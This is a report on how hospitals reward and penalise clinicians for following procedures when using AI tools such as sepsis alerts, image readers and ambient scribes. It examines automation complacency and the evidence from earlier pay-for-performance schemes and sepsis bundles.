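# Incentives for clinicians to follow procedures for AI systems, and the risk of automation complacency

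## What are clinicians asked to do, and what is automation complacency?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn staff when patients are getting worse, read scans, write notes and answer clinical questions. A doctor, nurse or other clinician usually still makes the decision or signs the document. Hospitals therefore write procedures for using the tools, largely so that someone catches the tools' mistakes, and can back these procedures with rewards and penalties, financial or otherwise. But people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less. Researchers call this automation complacency, and a badly chosen reward may encourage it.

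### The tools and how many physicians use them

Predictive alert software estimates a patient's risk of problems such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from their record, and notifies staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Image readers mark suspected disease on X-rays and other scans. Both are forms of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Language-model assistants, which use the same technology as ChatGPT, answer questions in prose, summarise research or a patient's chart, and draft messages.

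Older decision support systems follow rules that people wrote, while newer ones learn associations from past patients' data. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that errors in some of these newer systems are harder to detect, because nobody can readily explain how the inputs led to a prediction.

The latest adoption figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians in the United States answered in January and early February. Of these, 72% named at least one AI application that they had brought into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81% as the share of physicians who use AI. That headline figure includes 9% who were unsure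 which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the better figure for use, though it is self-reported and the association has changed the questions between years. Doximity, an online network for clinicians, found 63% among its members in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*.

Most of this use concerns text. In the American Medical Association survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% to help with diagnosis. But use for clinical decisions is growing. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, a language-model assistant for medical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries (51.9%)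 concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they have the least knowledge to check an answer against.

### The steps of a procedure

The wording differs from one hospital to another, but a procedure for an AI tool typically asks clinicians to do six things:

- Use only tools that the hospital has approved. The hospital cannot test or monitor the others, and physicians have their own doubts about them: 71% told the American Medical Association that they worried about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, against 42% for the institution's own.
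- Complete training. In the same survey 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and of those who had received some, only 11% described it as "a lot".
- Review the output and sign it. AHRQ, the United States government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's new role as that of a reviewer who accepts, rejects or revises what the tool produces.
- Respond to alerts, by acting on them or dismissing them. Some alerts are hard stops, which block an order until the clinician changes it or obtains permission.
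- Record overrides, often with a reason. An override is a decision to act against an AI alert or recommendation.
- Report faults. Physicians want this to be possible: a designated channel for feedback when problems arise came near the top of the conditions for adopting AI in the American Medical Association's survey.

Procedure adherence means doing these things. Most of them leave a computer record, so a hospital can count completed courses, signatures, answered alerts and logged overrides. Review is harder to observe, because a physician can sign text with one click without having read it.

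Clinicians can sometimes hardly review an algorithm's recommendation in any real sense. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) argues that when an algorithm draws on more factors than anyone could assess in the time a clinic allows, the clinician's approval is a formality, and software sold as decision support has become "decision substitution". In one of its examples, about discharge planning, an algorithm that uses only the medical record may recommend home physiotherapy for a patient who cannot walk on level ground and whose building has stairs at the entrance and inside. Asking about the patient's home will reveal the mistake, but rereading the record, however carefully, may not.

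Scribes raise a different difficulty because the physician has to check the draft against her memory of the conversation. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, and AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on scribes may therefore recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes.

### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

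Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* presents a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency. It lists three elements on which definitions generally agree: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result.

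The second element is hard to apply because "too little" needs a standard. If a tool errs once in a thousand cases, checking it as closely as one that errs once in ten would take time from other patients. A clinician can reasonably check less as a tool proves reliable, but she is complacent if she checks less than the remaining errors and their potential harm justify. A procedure that requires staff to review everything is easy to write, but they may not be able to follow it on a busy day.

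Automation bias is the related habit of giving automated advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Mosier and colleagues, in a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* (a study of algorithmic advice in hiring) quotes, describe people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of looking for information themselves. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. Each kind of clinical tool leaves room for both, as these invented cases show:

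| Tool | Error of omission | Error of commission |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive alert | No alert fires, and staff overlook the early signs of sepsis | A false alert fires, and the physician starts antibiotics that the patient does not need |
| Image reader | The software leaves a tumour unmarked, and the radiologist misses it | The software marks a harmless shadow, and the radiologist orders a biopsy |
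| Ambient scribe | The draft lacks an allergy that the patient mentioned, and the physician does not add it | The draft contains a wrong dose, and the physician prescribes from it |
| Language-model assistant | The answer leaves out a drug interaction, and the clinician does not look for one | The answer recommends an unsuitable drug, and the clinician orders it |

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study with real cases of the second sort. Clinicians accepted computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and some patients then received drugs they did not need.

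Researchers distinguish automation complacency from automation bias in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Saadeh and colleagues describe bias as the tendency to defer to the system, and complacency as a result of that tendency. A review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats the two as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. On this view, a clinician who has stopped looking at the scan will both miss a tumour the system failed to mark and accept a mark that is wrong.

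Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. They have different causes, and correcting one can lead to the other. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people complied less with alerts from a system that gave many false alarms, and lost trust in a system that made mistakes on easy cases, even when it was perfect on hard ones. A hospital can easily have both problems at once, with physicians who sign an AI scribe's drafts unread and nurses who dismiss a sepsis alert because the last ten were false.

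### When complacency rises

According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do, and when they are at the end of a shift. The evidence is better for the first two conditions than for the third.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that varied how often the automation failed. People detected more of the failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The same pattern would plausibly appear in a clinic. A physician who uses a tool on 30 patients a day will see about three errors a day if the tool is wrong in one case out of ten. If it is wrong in one case out of a thousand, she will see an error about once every 33 working days, and her checks between errors will bring her no reward.

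A more accurate tool can be safer for patients even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose errors fall from 10 per 100 cases to 1, and the share clinicians catch falls from 80% to 40%. The number of errors that get through still drops, from 2 per 100 cases to 0.6. The greater worry is a tool that becomes less reliable after clinicians have learned to trust it. Challen and colleagues give the example of models for predicting acute kidney injury, which produced more false positives as the condition became less common.

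Checking an AI system's output takes attention, and other tasks compete for it. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have manual tasks to do alongside the automated one. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It predates most of today's clinical AI, but it gives reason to doubt that the training step in a hospital's procedure will solve the problem by itself. Hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' workload, and AHRQ points out that clinicians may review the output less carefully in order to get that benefit.

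It is doubtful whether fatigue worsens complacency. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists it as an aggravating factor, alongside overload and complexity, but experimental results are more mixed. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) examined how a person's state changes the effects of a decision aid. In earlier work, they had observed tired operators compensating for lack of sleep by sampling more information.

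Smith and colleagues kept military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The 36 participants in the analysis did the task once without an aid, while alert, and three times with software that highlighted possible targets and was sometimes wrong. As the hours passed, their accuracy with the aid held steady, but they trusted it less and their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. One would not expect trust to fall if fatigue simply made people defer to the software. However, no session tested tired people without the aid, so the experiment cannot separate the software's contribution from the participants' own. The results also may not apply to physicians at the end of a night shift. For now, it is reasonable for a hospital to act as if fatigue raises complacency, though the evidence is weaker than for the other two conditions.

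### Following the procedure and agreeing with the tool

Advice agreement means that the clinician's final decision matches the AI tool's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. It is easy to confuse with procedure adherence, partly because "compliance" can mean either. An incentive scheme has to distinguish the two, as an invented example shows.

An AI tool gives yes-or-no answers on 100 cases and is wrong in 10. Clinician A always follows it. Clinician B overrules 8 of the 10 wrong outputs, but also 4 of the 90 right ones.

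| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed (over-reliance) | 10 | 2 |
| Right outputs overruled (under-reliance) | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement with the tool | 100% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |

A bonus for agreement goes to A, the less accurate of the two. If a clinician overrules *w* wrong outputs and *r* right ones, agreement is 100 − *w* − *r* and accuracy is 90 + *w* − *r*. Every override therefore lowers agreement, including those that correct a mistake, while accuracy rises as long as the good overrides outnumber the bad.

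The example assumes that every override reverses a yes-or-no answer, so that overruling a wrong output always produces a right one. Many clinical questions have more than two possible answers, so a physician can replace one wrong diagnosis with another. B is then more accurate than A only if at least 5 of the 8 justified overrides arrive at the correct answer. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although in medicine some errors are worse than others. Challen and colleagues describe dermatologists who over-diagnose malignant moles to be on the safe side. This caution lowers their measured accuracy, but Challen and colleagues consider it critical for safety.

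A hospital can't tell from these figures whether either clinician followed the procedure. A may have examined every scan and reached the tool's answer each time, or may have clicked "accept" a hundred times without looking. B may have recorded a reason for all 12 overrides or for none of them. The hospital can get the agreement rate from its computer system, but to learn that 8 of B's overrides were right and 4 were wrong, it needs the true answer in each case, which may come from a biopsy, a second reader or months of follow-up.

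## What rewards and penalties do hospitals use?

Hospitals' written AI policies rely on penalties, which range from retraining to dismissal. The violations they specify mostly involve patient privacy and unapproved tools, which are easier to define than careless review. Some nurses also describe informal pressure to go along with alerts. Many American physicians work under contracts that pay them more for treating more patients. These contracts predate the AI tools, but they affect how long a physician will spend checking an AI-written draft.

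### Penalties in written policies

The Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonprofit research organisation, published *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) in August with money from the nonprofit arm of the state's hospital association. A hospital ticks the clauses it wants, fills in the responsible officers and has the basis of a policy. The template shows what a hospital can readily adopt, though not how many have adopted it or how often anyone enforces such clauses. For staff who break the policy, it offers five sanctions:

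- verbal counselling and mandatory retraining
- a written warning in the employee's file
- suspension of access to AI tools
- peer review, in which members of the medical staff assess a colleague's conduct
- termination of employment or contract

The form gives each sanction its own checkbox. It doesn't specify which sanction applies to which breach or require a hospital to try milder ones first. The chief compliance officer decides on corrective action within ten business days. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) adds that every sanction must be consistent with employment agreements, state employment law and the medical staff's bylaws. The bylaws matter because many physicians in American hospitals are not hospital employees, so managers can't discipline them as they would a nurse or clerk.

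Suspending access is the only sanction on the list that is specific to AI, and how well it deters clinicians depends on the tool. A physician whose AI scribe spares her from typing notes in the evening would not want to lose it. Suspension would do little to deter a nurse who considers the sepsis alert a nuisance, and the hospital would be reluctant to turn the alert off for her patients.

The template also lists conduct that can lead to dismissal. Staff may not enter patient data into unapproved tools, bypass the hospital's purchasing and security checks, or use its AI for personal projects. They also may not use AI to impersonate clinicians, spread misinformation or harass people. Signing an unread note can still count as a violation, although it is not on this list, because two optional clauses tell clinical staff not to "defer to AI output without critical review" and require them to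 validate AI-assisted findings before these affect care. Every employee signs an acknowledgement form agreeing to comply with all provisions and accepting that violations may lead to dismissal.

So a radiologist who accepts the software's marks without checking them could in principle lose her job, but only if the hospital found out. KHI concedes that even unapproved tools are often difficult to detect, and suggests that hospitals use network management and software inventories to look for them. Inattentive reading is even harder to detect. The guide's minimum requirements for clinical staff are training and the use of approved tools only, so each hospital can decide whether to adopt the clause on critical review. Its minimum for human oversight does include review by a clinician, but does not set a standard for how careful the review should be.

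Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) has been in force at a group of New York hospitals since February 2025. Anyone who violates it, including students, volunteers and vendors, may face discipline up to immediate termination, but the policy has no graded list of sanctions. Users must carefully review inputs and outputs for errors and "remain vigilant" for risks. Clinicians who use AI to write part of a patient's record must check the text for accuracy and completeness and then sign it.

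Taken literally, this makes a lapse of vigilance grounds for dismissal. No hospital could apply that rule consistently, since even experts become complacent. A manager would be more likely to invoke it after a patient was harmed, while clinicians whose equally hasty checks did no damage would go unpunished. A penalty that is so rare and depends so much on luck probably does little to make clinicians check notes carefully on a busy afternoon.

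### Bans on free chatbots

According to the Public Service Association's *Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*, a senior manager at Health New Zealand, the national public health service, threatened staff with disciplinary action if they wrote clinical notes with free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The manager sent the warning in a memo to all mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua Lakes district. The association is a trade union and published its account to criticise the memo, though it agrees that health services must regulate AI carefully.

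Health New Zealand's national guidance, *Generative AI and Large Language Models*, bars employees from putting confidential patient information into unapproved tools and from using language models for any clinical decision. Employees who use the tools for other work are fully responsible for checking the results. The guidance names no penalty for breaking these rules, and the union's statement suggests that the manager based the threat on the general code of conduct.

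AusDoc's *Doctors banned from using ChatGPT to write medical notes* describes a similar order in Western Australia. The South Metropolitan Health Service told staff at five Perth hospitals by email to "cease immediately" using AI for patient notes. The state president of the Australian Medical Association said a single "medical geek" had prompted the order.

A penalty suits this kind of rule better than a duty to be vigilant, because staff know whether they have pasted a patient's history into a public chatbot and the hospital cannot take the data back. The Public Service Association objects that health workers turn to free tools because they are under enormous pressure. It predicts that threats will make them afraid to ask questions and lead them to hide their use of the tools. The union offers no data for this prediction, but it is plausible. A ban could reduce the number of people who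 use chatbots but also make the remaining users hide it, so that no colleague can help them spot a bad note.

Much depends on whether staff have an approved tool. RNZ's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* (2026) reported the health minister's announcement in March that every emergency department in New Zealand had access to an AI scribe. The Rotorua memo, however, went to mental health and addiction staff.

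### Freedom to override

KHI's template has an optional clause for hospitals that use predictive alerts, which lets clinicians reject the software's advice without penalty and without giving a reason. KHI advises most hospitals to adopt it, and warns against policies or workflows that penalise overrides "explicitly or implicitly". Under two related clauses, the chief medical officer periodically reviews patterns of overrides, and staff must not treat a risk score as a clinical decision in itself.

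Mount Sinai Health System's users must also "have the ability to override" a tool's decisions. This is a weaker protection than KHI's clause, which also addresses the fear of what will happen if a clinician overrides a tool and turns out to be wrong. A nurse may have that fear even if she is able to dismiss an alert.

KHI's decision not to require a reason for overrides is debatable. Hospitals often ask for one, which makes disagreeing with a recommendation take slightly longer than accepting it, since acceptance usually needs no explanation. But without reasons, a chief medical officer who sees that most physicians dismiss an alert cannot tell whether it is false, comes too late or repeats what they already know. KHI treats a high override rate as a sign that the alert's threshold may need adjustment, which is a sensible first guess. Asking about a small sample of overrides would give the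 officer better information and take little staff time.

Another optional clause in the template requires clinicians to document when and how AI informed a decision. KHI supplies a sample statement for the medical record that the attending physician decided independently, based on a full clinical assessment, and that the AI output was one input among several. A physician can paste this in whether or not it is true. If she does, an auditor would see perfect adherence to the procedure but could not tell from the record how carefully she had thought about the decision.

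Staff may override an alert, but they must file an incident report if the alert, or someone's failure to act on it, may have contributed to a patient's harm. Under the written policy, then, simply agreeing with alerts doesn't make a clinician safer. KHI describes the report as a way to find out whether the alert's design, threshold or workflow needs changing. Staff may not believe this, and they also face penalties from malpractice law and regulators that no hospital policy can waive.

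### Informal penalties

Nurses' accounts suggest that the rules on a ward can differ from the written ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes an alert that flagged sepsis in a leukaemia patient of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe was certain that the alarm was false and that the software had not accounted for his cancer. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the system flagged a patient, an override needed a physician's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew blood for the test, which exposed the patient to a risk of infection and could add to his bill, and the result was negative.

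UC Davis disputed her description of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the act is "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts may be sincere. A hospital can have a permissive policy that its nurses have never heard of, or that their supervisors apply more strictly. Nurses may also worry about the exception, because someone could call wrongly dismissing a sepsis alert a blatant breach. Nurses act on what they believe will happen to them, so a permissive policy does little good if they don't know about it or trust it.

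In a second case, the nurse refused to follow the protocol. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

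The article mentions no punishment. Hart faced an order from a colleague and an open argument, which a passing physician had to settle. The hospital would not comment on the case but said it saw AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's expertise.

The threat of discipline can lead a nurse to follow an alert that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose that she faces discipline only if she overrides a correct alert. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is right, *m* her loss from giving needless treatment, and *D* her loss from being disciplined. Her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*m* if she follows the alert and *pD* if she overrides it, so she will override it only if *p* is less than *m*/(*m* + *D*). If discipline is nine times as bad for her as giving needless treatment, she has to be more than 90% sure that the alert is wrong before she overrides it.

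For the patient's sake, if needless treatment does harm *h* and untreated sepsis does harm *H*, the nurse should override the alert when *p* is less than *h*/(*h* + *H*). Missed sepsis can kill and a blood test rarely does, so it is often right to follow an alert that is probably false. Fear of discipline may then lead the nurse to do what is better for the patient, as UC Davis might fairly have argued. But large volumes of fluid can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys are failing. This makes *h* large, so the nurse should override at much higher values of *p*, and the same fear works against the patient. A rule that penalises overrides in general therefore cannot suit both cases.

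At the Modesto hospital of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, according to Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there whom Scientific American interviewed. The rule requires staff to check each alert but leaves the decision to them, so it concerns following a procedure rather than agreeing with advice. Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts are false and says they draw staff away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.

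Damage to a clinician's reputation can also act as a penalty. UC Davis tried out the BioButton, a wearable sensor, in a cancer unit. Beebe told Scientific American that when she and other nurses questioned the device, people saw them as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying that its alerts had offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors. The nurses had said much the same.

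A survey by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, gives some idea of how common such constraints are, though the union is an interested party. The survey of its members ran from January to March 2024 and received over 2,300 responses. In facilities where software scores patients' risk of complications, likely outcome or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices capture images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the resulting assessments.

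The union was campaigning for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare, and nurses with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The questions also concern something narrower than overrides, since a nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to act against it. There are good reasons to keep the original score, because otherwise nobody could compare it with what later happened to the patient. The figures show that the software often gives responding nurses no place to record their disagreement, but not that 40% of nurses must obey it.

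In another of the union's surveys, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. This group is small and limited to nurses with a grievance, but their answers match Beebe's account better than the hospital's.

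In the same article, clinicians warn that staff who are penalized for overriding AI will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, said that newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. Breslin is a vice president of National Nurses United, and Beebe represents the union at UC Davis, so neither is a neutral witness. Nobody in the article measured whether penalties had made anyone less attentive. The warning is still plausible, because checking an alert takes effort, and a nurse who expects to follow it whatever she finds has little reason to check.

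### Pay for volume

Nurses in the United States are mostly paid by the hour, but many physicians can earn more if they do more work. Employers usually measure physicians' output in relative value units (RVUs), points that reflect how much work a service requires. AMN Healthcare, a recruiting firm, examined 1,420 searches it conducted for physicians and other senior clinicians between April 2024 and March 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *RVUs surpass quality in physician bonuses* reports that 66% of the contracts had a production bonus, up from 62% a year earlier. The share with a quality measure in the bonus fell from 31% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 and 16% in 2025.

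It is not entirely clear which total each of these percentages is based on. The American Medical Association's article *In physician bonuses, this key factor is on the wane* reports that 935 of the 1,420 searches offered a bonus, which is also 66%. The 16% may well refer only to contracts with a bonus, in which case quality counted in about one offer in ten. The data describe what one firm's clients offered to new recruits, and a count of contracts cannot show how much money depended on each measure. Even so, a fall by half in two years is large. The quality measures range from patient satisfaction to readmission rates, and neither would reveal that a physician had signed a note without reading it.

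Ambient scribes raise billed volume a little. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million outpatient visits. The researchers subtracted the change in non-adopters' billing from the change in adopters' billing after they began using the tool, so that a general rise in billing would not count as an effect of the scribe. Adopters gained 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and 0.80 visits a week (0.05 to 1.56). They billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit.

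Physicians were not randomly assigned to use scribes, and those who planned to see more patients may have been keener to adopt one. But billing in the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely. Insurers denied a similar proportion of claims in both groups, which is mildly reassuring about the billing, though insurers can seldom tell when a note records the wrong dose.

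*Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* argues that hospitals' business case for scribes increasingly rests on coding visits as more complex, which brings in more money. It cites a 2025 funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare advertised its effect on revenue. If so, productivity pay may affect which errors a physician corrects as well as how many. When a draft includes a condition that she barely discussed with the patient, leaving it in may raise her RVUs, while removing it takes time. She has a better financial reason to look for something billable that the scribe missed than to remove that condition.

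Suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day and could spend one extra minute checking each AI-drafted note. Those 20 minutes are roughly enough time for one more visit. If a visit brings her 1.5 RVUs at $50 each, checking costs her $75 a day. Raising the pay per RVU would increase that cost, even if the hospital's AI policy stayed the same. In the studies that Scientific American mentions, the time saved by AI scribes ranged from a negligible amount to 22 minutes a day, so the extra minute per note could use up nearly all the time saved.

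It is a fairly strong inference that physicians on productivity pay read their drafts less carefully, because their contracts pay them for extra visits but not for extra time spent reading drafts. None of these figures proves it, however. Some physicians will read their drafts in the evening without losing income, and most presumably care about getting the record right.

Doctors can face pressure to see more patients even when their pay doesn't depend on it. New Zealand's health minister, Simeon Brown, claimed that a doctor with an AI scribe sees on average one additional patient per shift, according to RNZ. He also said that 80% of surveyed staff at one Auckland emergency department had found the tool good for productivity or efficiency. The increase is a politician's claim backed by staff opinion. But if managers begin to plan for the additional patient, doctors will have less time to check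 the notes.

### Rewards for following AI procedures

KHI's template, Mount Sinai's policy and Health New Zealand's guidance offer no reward for completing training, reviewing drafts well or recording overrides. These policies, the contract data and the nurses' accounts contain no documented case of a hospital that pays or scores its clinicians for using AI or for following its AI procedures. This is weak evidence that no such scheme exists, because hospitals seldom publish their pay plans and a department could add an AI measure to its bonus without telling anyone outside.

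Hospitals could also reward clinicians with protected time, meaning paid hours without patients. This would support checking most directly, because careful review takes time. Neither of the two American documents provides for it, although both require training. The closest provision is an optional clause in KHI's template that has a hospital consider its staffing levels, especially at night, when it reviews how staff respond to alerts. KHI explains that a small hospital may be unable to respond as quickly as a tool designed around better-staffed hospitals requires. The clause could spare an overstretched nurse some blame without giving her more time.

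Examples of recognition are easier to find, but they are for things other than following procedures. At Mount Sinai anyone can propose an AI tool, and a wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, the system's chief digital transformation officer, told Scientific American that the programme has a high adoption rate partly because the nurse trains her colleagues with enthusiasm. Seeing one's own idea in use is a reward, and a respected nurse may well teach her peers a tool's weaknesses better than a standard course would. But the adoption rate only measures how many people use the tool, and would be just as high if they had all stopped checking its predictions.

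For many clinicians, the most tangible reward is the tool itself. In the Auckland survey reported by RNZ, 84% of staff said the scribe had improved their experience and wellbeing during a shift. A hospital can require staff to complete some of the procedure before they get access. Under KHI's template, staff may use high-risk tools only after completing training and obtaining written approval. Once a physician has access, though, the scribe saves her the same amount of typing whether or not she reads what it wrote, and she saves more time by not reading it.

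## Did earlier incentive programmes in hospitals make care safer?

For more than twenty years, governments and insurers have paid hospitals to follow clinical procedures. These schemes usually raised adherence to the rewarded steps a little, but the evidence that they saved lives is weak. None of them paid clinicians to check AI output, so they are only indirect evidence about AI procedures. They are still the longest record of the effects of paying for specific steps in patient care, and some cover sepsis, which AI alerts are also designed to detect.

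### Bonuses for hospitals and family doctors

The Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration began in 2003, when Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, invited hospitals to compete for bonuses. Participating hospitals reported data on 33 measures of care for conditions and operations such as heart attacks, pneumonia, coronary bypasses and hip replacements. Most measured processes, such as giving antibiotics on time, but some measured outcomes, such as survival at 30 days. According to *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013), hospitals in the top tenth earned an extra 2% of their Medicare payments, and those in the next tenth earned 1%. Poor performers could later lose 1% to 2%.

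The bonuses improved adherence. Patient Care Online reported that Peter Lindenauer and colleagues compared 207 of the participating hospitals with 406 that published their results but could not earn a bonus. Over two years, the hospitals with bonuses improved more on every composite score. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the extra improvement was between 2.6% and 4.1%.

Premier, the company that ran the programme with Medicare, made a much larger claim. It said in a press release that participating hospitals had improved quality by 11.8% and saved the lives of 1,284 heart attack patients. But the 11.8% includes all the improvement in those hospitals, and hospitals without bonuses were improving too. Lindenauer later told MDedge's *Leaders* that pay for performance certainly gets hospital leaders' attention, but that there was less evidence that it produced more than "very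 modest improvements" in care.

Ashish Jha and colleagues then compared deaths at 252 Premier hospitals with deaths at 3,363 hospitals that only reported their results, using records of more than 6 million patients from 2003 to 2009. At the start, about 12% of patients in both groups died within 30 days, and both rates fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter, or roughly one point over six years. Hospitals that had started with poor results, and so had the most room to improve, did no better with bonuses than without them. At the end, mortality after bypass surgery was higher in the Premier hospitals (4.12% against 3.34%), but there was no significant difference between the groups for any of the four conditions studied.

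Hospitals had volunteered for the programme, and 90% of them were private non-profits, against 61% of the comparison group. Irshad and colleagues add that many insurers were already paying their own bonuses, so some comparison hospitals may have had similar incentives. That would make the programme look less effective than it was. Even so, a large effect on deaths would probably have shown up among 6 million patients.

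Larger bonuses seem to have increased adherence without improving survival, which suggests that the size of the bonuses may not have been the problem. Earlier research had found the clearest gains in adherence at hospitals that could earn more. Jha and colleagues found no significantly greater effect on outcomes at those hospitals, according to a passage quoted by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group.

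The north-west of England copied the Premier scheme in 2008 and at first had better results. *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,825,518 admissions for eight conditions, three of which the scheme covered. Deaths from the covered conditions fell during the first 18 months, but the paper found that the reduction had not lasted at 42 months.

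British family doctors received far more money. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in 2004, they could raise their income by scoring points on 146 indicators covering ten chronic diseases, practice organisation and patients' experience. Irshad and colleagues report that doctors collected nearly 97% of the available points and earned £25,000 more on average. The new contract cost the National Health Service £1.76 billion more than planned.

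Practices did keep better registers of patients with chronic diseases and screened more older patients for cardiovascular risk. But the scheme also raised funding for primary care by a fifth, so practices could hire staff and buy equipment. Because it was nationwide, there were no similar British practices without the payments to compare them with. A score of 97% may mean that the payments transformed care, that the targets were easy, or that practices began to record what they already did. An incentive for AI procedures would raise the same question, because a physician could improve her record by starting to log her overrides, without changing her decisions.

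### Sepsis bundles

A sepsis bundle is a list of steps, such as blood tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, that staff must complete within a few hours of recognising sepsis. SEP-1, the US federal bundle, is all-or-nothing, so a hospital that misses one step gets no credit for that patient. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced SEP-1 in 2015 and at first paid hospitals only for reporting how often they completed it. In 2023 CMS announced that it would tie payment to performance. This gives hospitals a financial reason to want nurses to follow the sepsis protocol whenever an alert fires, as the nurse at UC Davis believed she had to.

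Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 studies of whether the bundle reduces deaths. None was a randomised trial, and Ford and colleagues judged that none had a low risk of bias. The studies address two different questions:

| Question | Studies | Found fewer deaths | Found no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
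| Do patients who receive the full bundle survive more often? | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Did survival improve after hospitals introduced SEP-1? | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The strongest study in the bundle's favour, by Townsend and colleagues, examined 245,740 Medicare patients. Of those who received the full bundle, 21.7% died within 30 days, compared with 30.3% of the others. Among patients matched for severity, other illnesses and source of infection, the gap was still 5.7 percentage points. If the bundle caused that difference, it would save about one life for every 18 patients treated.

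Completing the bundle probably did not cause all of the difference in deaths. Staff find it harder to complete every step for the sickest patients, because septic shock adds more steps. Patients who missed part of the bundle were much more likely to be in shock, even after matching. When Townsend and colleagues looked only at patients in shock, 38% of those who received the full six-hour bundle died, compared with 35% of those who did not. Patients with vague symptoms also die more often, and they are less likely to get the full bundle because their doctors are unsure that they have sepsis.

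The same problem would arise if a hospital compared patients whose clinicians followed an AI alert with patients whose clinicians overrode it. Clinicians follow an alert more readily when the case is clear, and patients with clear cases may do better anyway, so the comparison could make following the alert look safer than it is.

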